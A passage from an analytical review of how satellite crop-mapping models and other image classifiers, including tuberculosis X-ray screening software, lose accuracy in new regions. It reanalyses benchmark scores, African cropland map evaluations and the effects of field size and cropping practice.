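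The best model in both tests was a fine-tuned version of OlmoEarth. It scored 40.82 mIoU with local labels and 25.28 on unseen islands, or 62% of its score with local labels. Wolters and colleagues say that every method keeps roughly 55% to 65% of its score. Ai2's *A crop-mapping benchmark for the tropics*, a summary for a general audience, says instead that every model loses roughly half its accuracy.

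These percentages treat zero as the score of a useless map, but a map that shows only background scores about 10. Its IoU for background equals the share of pixels that really are background, and its IoU for each of the seven crops is zero. With 80.56% background in the standard test, its mIoU is 80.56 / 8, or 10.07. On the unseen islands, the corresponding average is 10.49. The share of useful performance that the best model keeps is then

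(25.28 − 10.49) / (40.82 − 10.07) = 14.79 / 30.75 = 48%

A linear classifier trained on AlphaEarth embeddings scores 27.68 inside its training regions and 15.78 outside them, so it keeps 57% of its score. If we first subtract the score of a map that labels everything as background from both numbers, it keeps only 30%.

The island scores show where the best model lost the most.

| Held-out territory | Best model | All-background map |
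|---|---|---|
| Réunion | 27.77 | 9.33 |
| Guadeloupe | 32.87 | 10.17 |
| Martinique | 36.54 | 10.18 |
| Guyane | 16.82 | 10.33 |
| Mayotte | 12.42 | 12.42 |
| Mean | 25.28 | 10.49 |

More than 99% of Mayotte's pixels are background, and no model did meaningfully better there than the all-background map. Wolters and colleagues advise readers to give that result little weight, yet it counts for a fifth of the average. The standard test pools the pixels from all territories before computing IoU, so Mayotte's few crop pixels hardly affect the score. Without Mayotte, the best model averages 28.50 on unseen islands, compared with 10.00 for the all-background map, and the share of its standard-test score that it keeps there rises from 48% to 60%.

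Absent crops also lower the scores, because some territories grow only some of the seven crops and Wolters and colleagues count the IoU of an absent crop as zero. On an island with five of the seven, even a perfect map would score only 75, because two of the eight classes would score zero. A perfect map could still score 100 on the pooled test, since every crop grows in at least one territory. If the four islands other than Mayotte each grew five crops, their average of 28.50 out of a possible 75 would equal 38 out of 100, which is close to the 40.82 with local labels. The actual number of crops varies, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that the scoring rule could account for a large part of the apparent loss.

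Some of the loss is certainly real. On Réunion, the AlphaEarth classifier scored 9.88, barely above the all-background map, while the best model scored 27.77 on the same pixels under the same rule, so absent crops cannot explain the difference. Small differences between models are weaker evidence, because an appendix to the paper gives the best model an average of 23.88 in a further run with Sentinel-2 images. The best model probably keeps more than the estimated 48%. A fairer estimate would compare the scores of models with and without local labels separately on each island.

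A few local labels can recover some of the loss, according to Wolters and colleagues' further tests.

### Published cropland maps in Africa

Benchmarks measure models under controlled conditions, but governments and aid agencies use finished maps. In *How accurate are existing land cover maps for agriculture in Sub-Saharan Africa?* (2023), Kerner, Nakalembe and colleagues checked 11 public maps in eight countries. The maps date from 2009 to 2020 and have pixels from 10 metres to 1 kilometre across. The researchers checked only how well the maps separated cropland from other land, which is easier than identifying the crop.

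The reference data consist of 3,386 points. In every country except Mali, Kerner and colleagues drew the points at random from the whole territory. At least two people labelled each point from monthly images with 3-metre pixels, without knowing how any map had classified it. The team kept only points on which all labellers agreed. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the most ambiguous places, so the maps may be less accurate on land in general than in the test.

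| Country | Crop points / all points | Mean precision | Mean recall | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mali | 10 / 447 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Uganda | 26 / 233 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Kenya | 36 / 573 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Togo | 51 / 182 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Zambia | 20 / 489 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Malawi | 31 / 154 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Tanzania | 431 / 1,201 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
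| Rwanda | 43 / 107 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The maps' errors differ by country. In Tanzania, most of the land marked as cropland is cropland, but the average map misses half of the cropland that exists. In Kenya, the average map includes about three quarters of the cropland, but more than half of the land it marks as cropland is something else.

Overall accuracy can be badly misleading, as results from Mali show. A global land cover map from Esri, a mapping software company, has an accuracy of about 97% there, the highest of any map tested. But only ten of the 447 points are cropland, and the map classified all ten as other land, so its recall for cropland is zero. Digital Earth Africa's map is slightly less accurate, at 96%, but its recall for cropland is 0.89.

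The Malian F1 scores are very uncertain, because missing just one of the ten crop points lowers recall by about ten percentage points. Kerner and colleagues give the average of 0.21 a standard error of 0.22. Cropland is also rare in Mali, which lowers F1 even when a map's error rates are the same. For example, a map might find 80% of cropland and wrongly mark 4% of other land as cropland. Where 40% of the land is cropland, as at the Rwandan points, its precision is 93% and its F1 is 86%, but where 2% is cropland, as in Mali, its precision is 29% and its F1 is 43%. So part of the difference in F1 between Mali and Rwanda comes from how much of the land is cropland.

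These scores also don't measure a loss relative to the places that supplied the training data, because several of the maps used African labels and Kerner and colleagues did not run the same test in Europe or North America. The closest available comparison is with the developers' own figures. The developers of Dynamic World, Google's global map, reported 88.9% accuracy for crops. In the eight African countries, the map found an average of 30% of the cropland. The two measures differ, but someone relying on the published figure would not expect the map to miss 70% of the cropland on average.

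### How far the maps agree

In each country, fewer than 0.5% of pixels are cropland in all 11 maps. The share that is non-cropland in all 11 is much larger, ranging from 16% in Rwanda to 70% in Mali.

The 0.5% exaggerates how poor the maps are, because it requires all 11 to agree. If each map correctly labelled 70% of cropland and their errors were independent, all 11 would correctly label only 0.7¹¹, or 2%, of it. In a country that is 20% cropland, that comes to 0.4% of all pixels. The maps also define cropland differently. Some include fallow land, orchards and plantations, while others count only crops sown and harvested within a year. A coffee farm can therefore be cropland on one map and forest on another without either map being wrong.

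For 24% of Rwanda's land, the maps split five to six on whether it is cropland. Much of the disagreement is at the edges of cropland, where Kerner and colleagues note that farming is also likely to expand.

Combining the maps by majority vote gives an average F1 of 0.65, the same as the two best single maps, the European Space Agency's WorldCover and the University of Maryland's GLAD. Voting works best when the maps make different mistakes, but some of these maps share sources, and one combines others in the test.

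### Effects on readings of crop condition

Food-security monitors use a cropland map as a mask. They discard the pixels outside it, average NDVI over the rest, and compare the result with earlier years. If the mask includes land that isn't cropland, the average partly reflects that land instead of crops.

To measure the effect, Kerner and colleagues applied each of the 11 maps to the same NDVI data. The European Space Agency's older GlobCover map gave much higher values than the others in Malawi, Tanzania, Rwanda and Zambia, which would make crops look healthier than they were. The NDVI curves diverged most in Kenya, even though the maps agreed on 61% of Kenyan pixels. So maps that agree on most of a country's pixels can still lead to different assessments of its harvest.

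A poor crop mask could hide a drought. Suppose crops have an NDVI of 0.40 in a normal year and 0.30 in a drought, while forest stays at 0.80. With a correct mask, average NDVI falls by 25%. If 30% of the masked area is forest, the average falls from 0.52 to 0.45, or only 13%. Kerner and colleagues used NDVI data with 500-metre pixels in their test, and they expect the maps to diverge more with finer data.

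### Finer pixels and newer maps

There is only weak evidence that finer images improve accuracy. Across the 11 maps, the correlation between pixel size and average F1 is −0.18, a slight advantage for finer maps. Without the two coarsest maps, it is +0.26, a slight advantage for coarser ones. With so few maps, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. Precision is somewhat better on finer maps in both cases, with a correlation of −0.43, but this could also be chance.

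Among individual maps, too, smaller pixels do not always mean higher accuracy. GLAD, with 30-metre pixels, has an average F1 of 0.65, as does WorldCover with 10-metre pixels. Dynamic World and Esri's map also have 10-metre pixels but average only 0.34 and 0.43. Kerner and colleagues suggest that these two may also score low because their models classify single images or composites instead of a sequence over the season. They also find that models fitted to a particular region tend to do better than single global models, although WorldCover, a global model, is a strong exception.

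Maps based on embeddings have since improved on these results in at least one country. In *Cropland Mapping using Geospatial Embeddings*, Zvonkov, Tseng and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on labels from Togo and tested them on Togolese points that appear to overlap with Kerner and colleagues' data. The map based on Presto embeddings had an F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.75 for both AlphaEarth and WorldCover and 0.71 for GLAD. Generating the Presto embeddings for the whole country took 16 hours and cost about $313.

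The improvement rests on few observations. Presto's recall is 78% and WorldCover's is 65%, a difference of seven of the 51 crop points. AlphaEarth was also at a disadvantage because its embeddings describe 2021, while Presto's describe 2019 and early 2020, closer to the date of the labels. Zvonkov and colleagues add that the developers of both embedding models had already benchmarked them on this test set. The classifiers were trained on Togolese labels, so their scores do not measure how well the embeddings would work in a country without labels.

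Brown and colleagues also tested AlphaEarth on the reference data from all eight countries and found one of its larger improvements over competing methods there. But they trained their classifier on 400 of the points, which left only 118 crop points for testing. Kerner and colleagues had asked researchers to use the points only for a final, independent check, not for training. AlphaEarth's result therefore shows what a model can do with a few hundred African labels, and it can't be ranked against the 11 published maps.

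## Why small fields and unfamiliar cropping systems cause errors

Accuracy can fall in a new region because the fields are too small for the satellite's pixels, or because farmers there plant at different times, mix their crops or grow crops that were not in the model's training data. Smallholder regions often have all of these features, which makes the causes hard to tell apart. The effect of field size is the easiest to work out, since it depends only on the sizes of the field and the pixel.

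### How much of a field lies in unmixed pixels

Take a square field with sides of length s on a grid of square pixels with sides of length p, and let the field's edges run parallel to the grid. The pixels at each end of a row usually stick out into the neighbouring land. How much of the row the whole pixels cover depends on where the grid happens to fall, but on average it is s − p. The same is true in the other direction, so for any field at least as wide as a pixel, the expected share of its area in unmixed pixels is

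((s − p) / s)²

*Evaluating AlphaEarth Embeddings for Crop Classification* (Goyal, Sar and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset from northern India in which the median field covers 0.148 hectares. A square field of that size is 38.5 metres wide. If it is aligned with the pixel grid, an average of (28.5 / 38.5)², or 55%, of the 10-metre pixels centred in the field lie entirely inside it. For a 10-hectare field, which is 316 metres wide, the share is 94%.

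| Field size | 3 m pixels | 10 m pixels | 20 m pixels | 30 m pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.091 ha | 81% | 45% | 11% | 0% |
| 0.148 ha | 85% | 55% | 23% | 5% |
| 1 ha | 94% | 81% | 64% | 49% |
| 10 ha | 98% | 94% | 88% | 82% |

The median rice field in the Indian state of Telangana is the smallest in the table. The company Planet sells images with 3-metre pixels, Sentinel-2 has bands at 10 and 20 metres, and Landsat images have 30-metre pixels.

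Training data from 10-hectare fields contains few mixed pixels, whereas nearly half the area of the Indian fields lies in them. A difference in field size can therefore cause a geographic distribution shift even if the crop, soil and calendar are the same.

The 10-metre column is also too favourable to Sentinel-2. Tong and Wang found that their classifier relied mainly on seven bands between red and short-wave infrared, which respond to chlorophyll, leaf structure and water. Six of these bands have 20-metre pixels, and at that size only 23% of the median Indian field is covered by unmixed pixels.

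Real fields are rarely square. A strip 15 metres wide with the same area as the median Indian field has only about 30% of its area in unmixed 10-metre pixels, and a field at an angle to the grid also has fewer unmixed pixels. But a mixed pixel does no harm if both fields grow the same crop, and little if 90% of it lies in one field, so the formula's estimate of how often pixels are mixed does not measure how often mixing causes an error.

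### Accuracy by field size in Telangana

Accuracy can drop only modestly on small fields when researchers fit the method to the area. *Satellite-based Rabi rice paddy field mapping in India* mapped irrigated winter rice in 32 districts of Telangana with an overall accuracy of 93.3%. Accuracy was 6.8 percentage points lower on tiny fields (under 0.2 hectares) than on medium ones (0.8 to 4 hectares). About 79% of the paddy fields are tiny, so the lower accuracy applies to most of them.

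In districts where rice was hard to tell from other vegetation, the team usually required a pixel's NDVI to rise by at least 0.15 during growth to count as rice. Where fields were very small, the team lowered this threshold to about 0.05, because pixels that mixed rice with the surrounding land showed a more gradual rise. A lower threshold finds more small fields but also mislabels more other land as rice.

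The mapped rice area for the whole state was within 1.4% of the official 742,508 hectares. Errors in individual districts ranged from −49% to +65% but largely cancelled out. Field size alone did not explain these errors. The map was within 0.4% of the official area in Nalgonda, where the sampled fields averaged 0.23 hectares, but 3.9% too low in Nizamabad, where they averaged 0.71 hectares.

The 93.3% may be somewhat high, since the team set its thresholds using hand-drawn fields and seems to have tested the map on the same ones.

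### Field outlines from sharper images

Pixel size matters more when the task is to draw each field's outline. In *Fields of the Planet*, Corley, Robinson and colleagues (2026) added Planet's 3-metre images to Fields of the World, a collection of field outlines from 24 countries with matching Sentinel-2 images. The new images cover the same places and seasons, so the researchers could train the same type of model on each set and compare the results.

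Before training, researchers measured how many fields each pixel grid can represent. They drew the true field outlines onto the pixels, traced the fields back from the result and counted how many stayed separate. Two adjacent fields stay separate only if a line of boundary pixels fits between them, and at 10-metre resolution that line takes up much of a small field.

They scored the trained models with panoptic quality, which runs from 0 to 100. A predicted field matches a real one if their IoU is above 0.5. Panoptic quality is the F1 of these matches multiplied by their average IoU, so a model loses points if it misses, merges or invents fields, or gets their shapes wrong. The scores below are averages over ten countries.

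| Field size | Separable at 10 m | Separable at 3 m | Quality, Sentinel-2 | Quality, Sentinel-2 enlarged | Quality, Planet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5 ha | 7.5% | 88.3% | 5.8 | 11.8 | 15.7 |
| 0.5 to 2 ha | 73.6% | 99.2% | 25.3 | 33.7 | 39.2 |
| 2 ha or more | 96.6% | 98.1% | 33.8 | 36.1 | 52.0 |

For the "enlarged" column, Corley and colleagues stretched the Sentinel-2 images onto a finer grid, which adds pixels but no new detail. This accounts for 6.0 of the 9.9 points that small fields gain from Planet's images, but only 2.3 of the 18.2 points that large fields gain. Although small fields gain fewer points, their score nearly triples, which is the largest proportional gain.

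Sharper images don't solve most of the problem either. At 3-metre resolution, the pixel grid can represent 88% of small fields, but the model scores only 15.7 on them. Corley and colleagues point out that some boundaries in Portugal and Germany are property lines with no visible edge, so higher resolution would not reveal them.

Eight of the ten countries are European, and the others are Cambodia and South Africa. Corley and colleagues left Kenya out because only some of its fields are labelled. The evidence for African and Indian smallholdings is therefore indirect.

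On a pixel-based score, Planet's images did better in only 11 of 22 regions. This fits the weak link between resolution and accuracy in published African cropland maps. If a model merges two wheat fields, it can still label every pixel with the right crop. The error therefore matters little for a crop map, but it matters a great deal to a subsidy office that checks the area of each parcel. Planet's images also usually require a paid or programme licence, which limits access.

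### The global field-boundary map in Zambia and Ethiopia

In *The first global agricultural field boundary map at 10 m resolution*, Robinson, Muhawenayo and colleagues (2026) applied a model trained on Fields of the World to Sentinel-2 images of nearly all the world's land. The maps for 2024 and 2025 together contain 3.17 billion field outlines. In Austria, where complete farm records exist, the map had an F1 of 0.89 for identifying which pixels belong to fields.

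Because Zambia has no public field outlines to test against, Robinson and colleagues compared their map with one that a similar model had produced from Planet images and African training labels.

| Zambia | Global map, all outlines | Global map, filtered | Comparison map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields | 39.4 million | 6.9 million | 7.7 million |
| Median field | 0.06 ha | 0.07 ha | 0.31 ha |
| Total area | not reported | 1.9 million ha | 9.2 million ha |

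A field of the median size, 0.07 hectares, covers only seven Sentinel-2 pixels. Robinson and colleagues conclude that their model splits single fields into clusters of tiny fragments.

Fragmentation alone can't explain the small total area, because the pieces of a field still add up to most of its area. The filter probably contributes too. It removes outlines where a second model predicts that the map is unreliable, and in Zambia it removed 32.5 million of them. If those outlines were on average as large as the ones it kept, the unfiltered map would cover about 10.8 million hectares, more than the comparison map.

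Neither map is ground truth. The true median field size may be below 0.31 hectares, because the African labels behind the comparison map are skewed towards larger fields.

The filter also works worst where users most need the map. Robinson and colleagues trained it on the same 24 countries, and it gives low confidence to landscapes that look different from those in its training data. It kept every outline at a site in the Beauce, a plain of large French farms, but removed every outline at a site in the Arsi highlands of Ethiopia, although the unfiltered outlines there appeared to match real smallholder fields. The default map shows no farmland at the Ethiopian site, so Robinson and colleagues advise users in such regions to examine the unfiltered version.

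Seventeen of the 24 training countries are European. The training data contain nothing from North America, China or Australia, no paddy rice outside Cambodia and Vietnam, and no irrigated dryland or terraced highland farming. They also lack northern boreal farming, and in Finland F1 drops from 0.83 in the south to below 0.13 in Lapland, where the model mistook forest clearings, bogs and wet meadows for fields. Cropland is very rare in Lapland, which lowers F1 by itself, but these errors show that an unfamiliar landscape can mislead the model even where there is no smallholder farming.

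### How farming practices change the seasonal curve

Anything that changes a crop's seasonal curve can mislead a classifier, even in a field large enough to fill hundreds of pixels.

Later planting delays the whole curve, by up to 50 days between districts in Telangana. Growth rates also differ between districts, which stretches or compresses the curve. The leafy stage before flowering lasted 17 days in one district and 50 in another. The researchers first grouped the districts into four clusters with shared settings, but planting dates within a cluster still differed by up to ten days. Using separate settings for each district raised accuracy by 8.0 percentage points, though not all of that gain comes from timing, because the researchers also adjusted the brightness thresholds.

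Map-makers can use satellite images from the same dates everywhere or shift the dates to match the local season. Long, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in their review of crop-mapping methods, *From Time-series Generation, Model Selection to Transfer Learning*, that few studies have compared the two approaches and that researchers have not agreed on which is better.

Clouds leave gaps in the curve. Suppose a crop's NDVI is 0.50 on 10 July, peaks at 0.80 in early August and falls to 0.55 by 30 August. If clouds hide everything between the first and last dates, the usual remedy of drawing a straight line between them makes it seem that the crop's NDVI never exceeded 0.55. Rain-fed crops are especially affected because they grow in the rainy season. Long and colleagues note that radar satellites can fill some of the gaps because radar passes through cloud. Tong and Wang discarded any pixel with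 gaps too long to fill, so their accuracy figures apply to places with fairly clear skies.

When farmers grow several crops in one plot, a practice called intercropping, the satellite records a blend of the crops' seasonal curves. If one crop peaks in August and another in October, the pixel may show a single low, broad hump that resembles neither crop's curve. Smaller pixels can separate neighbouring fields, but only pixels narrower than the rows can separate crops planted in alternating rows.

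Labels often ignore the second crop in an intercropped field. In *Embedding-based Crop Type Classification in the Groundnut Basin of Senegal*, Lisaius, Keshav and colleagues (2026) used field records from 2018, 2019 and 2021 and kept only the main crop of each plot. According to the records, 78% of groundnut fields were intercropped in 2018, none in 2019 and 11% in 2021. Farming is unlikely to have changed that much, and Lisaius and colleagues suspect that the collection methods changed instead.

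Crop classification in Senegal was most accurate in 2018, the year with the most recorded intercropping. The best method, which used embeddings from a model called TESSERA, identified 85% of crops correctly that year, 69% in 2019 and 57% in 2021. The 2021 test had eight crop classes instead of five, and Lisaius and colleagues suspect that the later labels were poorer. Inconsistent labels may have reduced accuracy more than intercropping did, but the data are not sufficient to confirm this.

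Sparse crops flatten the curve because bare soil shows between the plants. Suppose plants cover 40% of a pixel and bare soil covers the rest, with the same reflectances as the dense crop and soil in the earlier NDVI example. The pixel reflects 31.2% of near-infrared light and 12.8% of red light, so its NDVI is (31.2 − 12.8) / (31.2 + 12.8), or 0.42, compared with 0.80 for full cover. A classifier trained on well-fertilised maize has few examples of maize whose NDVI never rises above 0.42.

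A classifier can also only assign classes it was trained on. Mustard is the second most common crop in Goyal and colleagues' Indian data, with 25% of the fields. Maize, rice and wheat make up only 63%, so a model trained on just those three would mislabel at least 37% of the fields. Fields of the World deliberately covers only annual crops, so the global boundary model was never trained to outline orchards or other tree crops, which some maps mislabel as forest.

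### From the United States to India

Goyal and colleagues tested whether AlphaEarth's embeddings help a classifier handle these differences. They trained classifiers on fields in five US counties, from California to Mississippi, and tested them on 3,890 fields in India, then trained on the Indian fields and tested on the US ones. Both tests used only the three crops common to the two datasets.

They compared the 64 embedding numbers with three simpler descriptions of a field: its typical brightness in six Sentinel-2 bands, four measures of its NDVI curve, and a few numbers from a harmonic model. The harmonic model fits a smooth wave to the season,

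v(t) = a + b cos(2πt/T) + c sin(2πt/T)

where v is the satellite signal at time t and T is the length of one cycle. The fitted values of b and c determine how high the wave rises and when it peaks. In the US data, the timing of the peak separated crops better than its height did.

Within the United States, the embeddings did best. Goyal and colleagues held out one county at a time and averaged macro-F1 over six types of classifier. The average was 0.34 with embeddings and 0.22 to 0.27 with the simpler descriptions. Only the embeddings clearly separated fields with different crop rotations, such as maize every year and maize alternating with soybeans.

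Between the countries, the ranking reversed.

| Transfer | AlphaEarth embeddings | Harmonic curves |
|---|---|---|
| United States to India | 0.326 | 0.493 |
| India to United States | 0.198 | 0.389 |

These macro-F1 scores are not comparable with the 0.34 between counties, because the county test covered many more crops. A better baseline is a map that labels every field as wheat. Wheat makes up 83% of the Indian fields that grow one of the three crops, so this map would have a macro-F1 of about 0.30. The embeddings scored barely higher than that, and the harmonic curves scored clearly higher.

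Goyal and colleagues attribute the reversal to how much each measure differs between countries. Embeddings of Indian fields lie far from those of American fields, while the harmonic and NDVI measures overlap more. Tong and Wang similarly suggest that embeddings contain information about a place's climate and terrain that helps inside the training region but causes errors elsewhere.

The embeddings may also have been at a disadvantage because each one covers a calendar year. Winter crops in northern India grow from about October to March, so an AlphaEarth embedding, which runs from January to December, combines the end of one season with the start of the next. Goyal and colleagues could choose a window that fits the Indian season for the other descriptions. They also used the embeddings as published and expect that adapting them to the region would improve the result.

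The embeddings held up better than NDVI on small fields. Their F1, weighted by how common each crop is, stayed at 0.75 or above for fields larger than 0.2 hectares. The F1 of NDVI-based models fell by about 0.30 on fields under 0.1 hectares, which make up a third of the Indian sample. But the median Indian field is smaller than 0.2 hectares, so more than half of Indian fields are too small for the 0.75 figure to cover.

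The field-size comparison also can't separate the effect of field size from that of country, because nearly all the Indian fields are under 0.5 hectares and all the American ones are over 5. Some of the American "fields" are blocks of adjoining fields with the same crop, and the largest block covers more than 19,000 hectares. The Indian data come from a single season, and 94% of the fields are in Uttar Pradesh, so the results may not hold for the rest of India.

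### Strong transfer between well-recorded countries

Tong and Wang got a more hopeful result with CropNet, a small neural network that detects patterns across neighbouring dates and bands at once. They trained it in one country and tested it in another, using no labels from the second. Each row of the table shows the average accuracy for three country pairs.

| Transfer | CropNet | AlphaEarth embeddings | Harmonic curves |
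|---|---|---|---|
| France to its neighbours | 97% | 94% | 74% |
| Between northern continents | 84% | 60% | 60% |
| North to south | 80% | 35% | 55% |

The neighbours are Belgium, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The southern countries are Australia and Argentina.

Two of the experiments suggest that timing causes much of the loss. In the first, Tong and Wang gave identical satellite data to a plain network, which ties each value to a fixed date, and a flexible network, which can recognise the same pattern at a different date. When trained on French data and tested in Belgium, both were about 96% accurate. When tested in north-east China, the plain network was 45% accurate and the flexible one 77%.

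Randomly shifting the growing season in the training data by up to about a month raised CropNet's accuracy from 73.3% to 79.4% when it was trained in France and tested in the United States. Also varying the speed of growth and the overall brightness added only one more percentage point.

The calendar may also help explain why AlphaEarth's accuracy collapsed in the Southern Hemisphere. Its embeddings again covered the calendar year and so split the growing season, which Tong and Wang had avoided in their own satellite data. This can't be the whole explanation, because Presto's embeddings, which they computed from matching months, also did badly there, with accuracies from 33% to 45%. However, AlphaEarth was 80% accurate when transferred from France to the United States, better than CropNet without the shifted training data.

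All of these countries have good crop records, and most are rich. Tong and Wang state that their data contain little intercropping and no very low yields. The lowest average maize yield in their data is 5.1 tonnes per hectare, in Argentina, whereas Nigerian maize in the cross-country yield study averaged about 1.3 tonnes. They found no consistent link between yield and accuracy within the range they studied, but they warn that the much lower yields of many African farms could still affect accuracy.

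Small fields are also largely missing from the samples. Tong and Wang avoided mislabelled edges by ignoring everything within 30 metres of the edge of a mapped patch. A field therefore has to be more than 60 metres wide, or lie inside a larger block of the same crop, to supply any samples. The median Indian field, at 38.5 metres, would usually supply none. Tong and Wang also dropped some crops that the source maps identified poorly, which makes the test easier than a new country would be.

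### A model moved from Mali to Uganda

In *Cross-Regional Transferability of AI Crop-Type Mapping*, António, Kimani and colleagues (2024) tested whether developers short of African labels could use one African country's labels in another. They studied Baraouéli in Mali and Karamoja in Uganda, two semi-arid areas where smallholders grow maize and sorghum on fields of roughly 0.5 to 5 hectares. But Karamoja lies almost 1,000 metres higher, and its rains usually start in April instead of June.

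Three types of classifier sorted pixels into maize, sorghum, trees, buildings, bare soil and water. When tested in the area that supplied their labels, they averaged 98% accuracy in Mali and 90% in Uganda. When trained in one area and tested in the other, they were between 11% and 19% accurate, about the same as random guessing among six classes. When the only classes were maize and sorghum, accuracy was between 42% and 53%, again no better than random guessing.

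Two of the classifiers trained in Mali labelled every Ugandan crop pixel as sorghum. Because about half of those pixels were sorghum, this gives an F1 of 0.65 without any ability to tell the crops apart. António and colleagues see promise in sorghum's F1, which reached 0.67 after the move to Uganda, but that is only 0.02 higher.

Farming differences can't explain the whole collapse in performance, because the transferred models also misclassified water. One labelled almost every Ugandan pixel as water, yet misclassified the pixels that were water. António and colleagues used one image per month in Mali but merged many images per month in Uganda. The images also came from different years, 2019 and 2017, and were not corrected for atmospheric effects. Any of these could have shifted the brightness values for every type of land cover.

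The local scores are probably also too high. The Malian crop labels came from only 38 fields, and the team split points at random, so training and test points often came from the same field. The transfer test is still a warning against treating Africa as one region, since labels from one semi-arid area did not produce a usable crop map of another. It does not show how well a transferred model would perform with consistently processed images.

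### Which cause matters most

Pixel size is clearly a major cause of errors in field outlines, because a 10-metre grid merges most small fields before a model makes any prediction. For crop type, unfamiliar seasons and growing conditions probably cause more of the accuracy loss between continents than pixel size does. CropNet's accuracy fell from 97% among neighbouring countries to about 80% between hemispheres, even though Tong and Wang had removed nearly all the mixed pixels.

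The Indian results are consistent with this. Embeddings worked better on small fields than NDVI did but transferred worst between countries, so mixed pixels are unlikely to be the main reason they failed. Small fields can also be mapped with local labels. When Goyal and colleagues trained on Indian fields, brightness in six Sentinel-2 bands was enough to identify maize with an F1 of 0.93.

This ranking may not hold for the poorest farming regions. None of these studies separately measured the effect of intercropping or very low yields, and these regions also tend to have cloudier growing seasons and less reliable labels. In Senegal, a TESSERA-based model trained on 2018 labels was 63% accurate on 2019 fields in the same area, compared with 85% on 2018 fields. Field size and geography can't explain most of that drop. The remaining explanations are the weather, the labels and the farmers' choices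 that year.

Researchers could isolate the effect of field size by coarsening images of large American fields, which leaves the crop, calendar and labels unchanged. In 82-metre pixels, a 10-hectare field has the same share of unmixed area as the median Indian field in 10-metre pixels. If accuracy fell only slightly, most of the loss in India would have to come from something other than mixed pixels.

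## Similar failures in ground photographs, drone images and medical scans

Image classifiers for phone photographs, aerial images and X-rays also lose accuracy in new places. These images do not depend on 10-metre pixels or a full season of satellite passes, so they help show which causes of the regional accuracy gap are specific to satellites.

### Leaves, trees and roofs

A crop-disease classifier identifies the crop and the disease from a photograph of a leaf. In *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016) trained one on PlantVillage, a collection of 54,306 photographs of single leaves against plain backgrounds. Their best network, choosing among 38 classes, correctly classified 99.35% of held-out photographs from the same collection, but only about 31% of photographs from other online sources. Random guessing would score 2.6%, so the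 network had learned something about disease, but not enough for a farmer to rely on it.

The backgrounds probably account for part of the difference. In *Uncovering Bias in the PlantVillage Dataset*, Noyan (2022) trained a classifier on only eight background pixels from each photograph and still got 49% accuracy. The classifier could evidently infer many of the labels from the colour and lighting of the background, which don't help in a farmer's field. The drop of 68 percentage points therefore comes from a change in how people took the photographs rather than a change of region, and it could occur between a laboratory and a neighbouring field.

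Tree detectors have transferred better, at least within one country. *Cross-site learning in deep learning RGB tree crown detection* (Weinstein, Marconi and colleagues, 2020) used aerial images of several types of US forest. A model trained on one type generally did worse on another, especially if the two differed in structure. But a single model trained on all the sites did at least as well as the local models. The test doesn't cover landscapes that no US forest closely resembles, such as Indian farmland with scattered trees.

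PLACE reports that models trained largely on North American images have sometimes classified Caribbean homes as parking lots, because the homes have flat concrete roofs designed to withstand hurricanes. It cites no study or error rate, and it has an interest in the matter because it collects images in such regions. Development Seed, a mapping company, used a model to find high-voltage towers in satellite images of Pakistan. The model worked relatively well in mountainous desert but marked many nonexistent towers in the eastern farmland, where none of its training data came from.

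### Household objects

At about the same time, Google researchers reported, in a paper that Development Seed quotes, "an observable amerocentric and eurocentric representation bias" in ImageNet and Open Images, two standard collections of everyday photographs used to train models.

In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) tested publicly available recognition systems on Dollar Street, a set of photographs of household items from homes around the world that also records each family's income. The systems made about 10% more errors on items from homes with monthly incomes below $50 than on items from homes with monthly incomes above $3,500. They were also 15% to 20% better at recognising items from the United States than items from Somalia or Burkina Faso.

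DeVries and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to objects that look different, such as dish soap that comes as a bar instead of in a bottle, and objects in unfamiliar surroundings, such as a toothbrush outside a bathroom.

The gap persists in CLIP, a vision-language model trained on captioned web images. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea, 2023) tested CLIP on Dollar Street and found that it performed consistently worse on images from poorer households, across topics and countries. Income therefore matters within countries as well as between them, and a country's average score can hide worse performance for its poorer households.

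### The South African tuberculosis result

Tuberculosis programmes use computer-aided detection (CAD) software on chest X-rays to decide who should have a laboratory test. The software gives each X-ray an abnormality score, and the programme tests everyone whose score reaches a chosen threshold.

The blog Under Development cites a South African screening study in which tuberculosis software validated elsewhere picked out only about a quarter of the abnormal X-rays. The figure comes from Vukuzazi, a survey that took mobile clinics around a rural district of KwaZulu-Natal in 2018 and 2019. The survey team used version 5 of CAD4TB, a Dutch product that scores X-rays from 0 to 100. For a pilot with 1,090 people, the team set the threshold at 60 because earlier studies had found that a threshold of about 60 to 65 detected more than 80% of tuberculosis cases. A radiologist judged 198 of the pilot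 X-rays abnormal, but only 54 of them, or 27%, had reached the threshold.

The team then lowered the threshold to 25, and the same software flagged 85% of the abnormal X-rays from the pilot. The earlier low figure therefore resulted mainly from the threshold, which the team had taken from other populations.

It also refers to abnormal lungs, not to tuberculosis. Across the whole survey, 99 of 9,914 people had laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis, and about two-thirds of those 99 scored 60 or more. The true share may be lower, because the team did not test people who had no symptoms and scored below 25, so it would have missed any cases among them.

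With a suitable threshold, the software came close to matching the radiologist, who flagged 81% of the confirmed cases and cleared 67% of the people without the disease. Version 5 with a threshold of 39 flagged 83% and cleared 55%, while version 6 with a threshold of 47 flagged 83% and cleared 63%. These better results required many sputum tests, as the survey used a much lower threshold of 25, together with symptoms, and sent 60% of the participants for testing.

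Under Development also cites a skin-diagnosis app tested in Uganda. Its top five suggestions included the right diagnosis for only 17% of cases, and for none of the fungal infections, the most common condition in the sample. Its developers had reported about 70% accuracy on their own data, which came largely from people with light skin. The app ranks diagnoses and has no threshold to adjust, so missing training examples are a more likely cause of the failure.

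### How a fixed threshold fails

For a threshold t, two probabilities describe a test:

sensitivity(t) = P(score ≥ t | tuberculosis)

specificity(t) = P(score < t | no tuberculosis)

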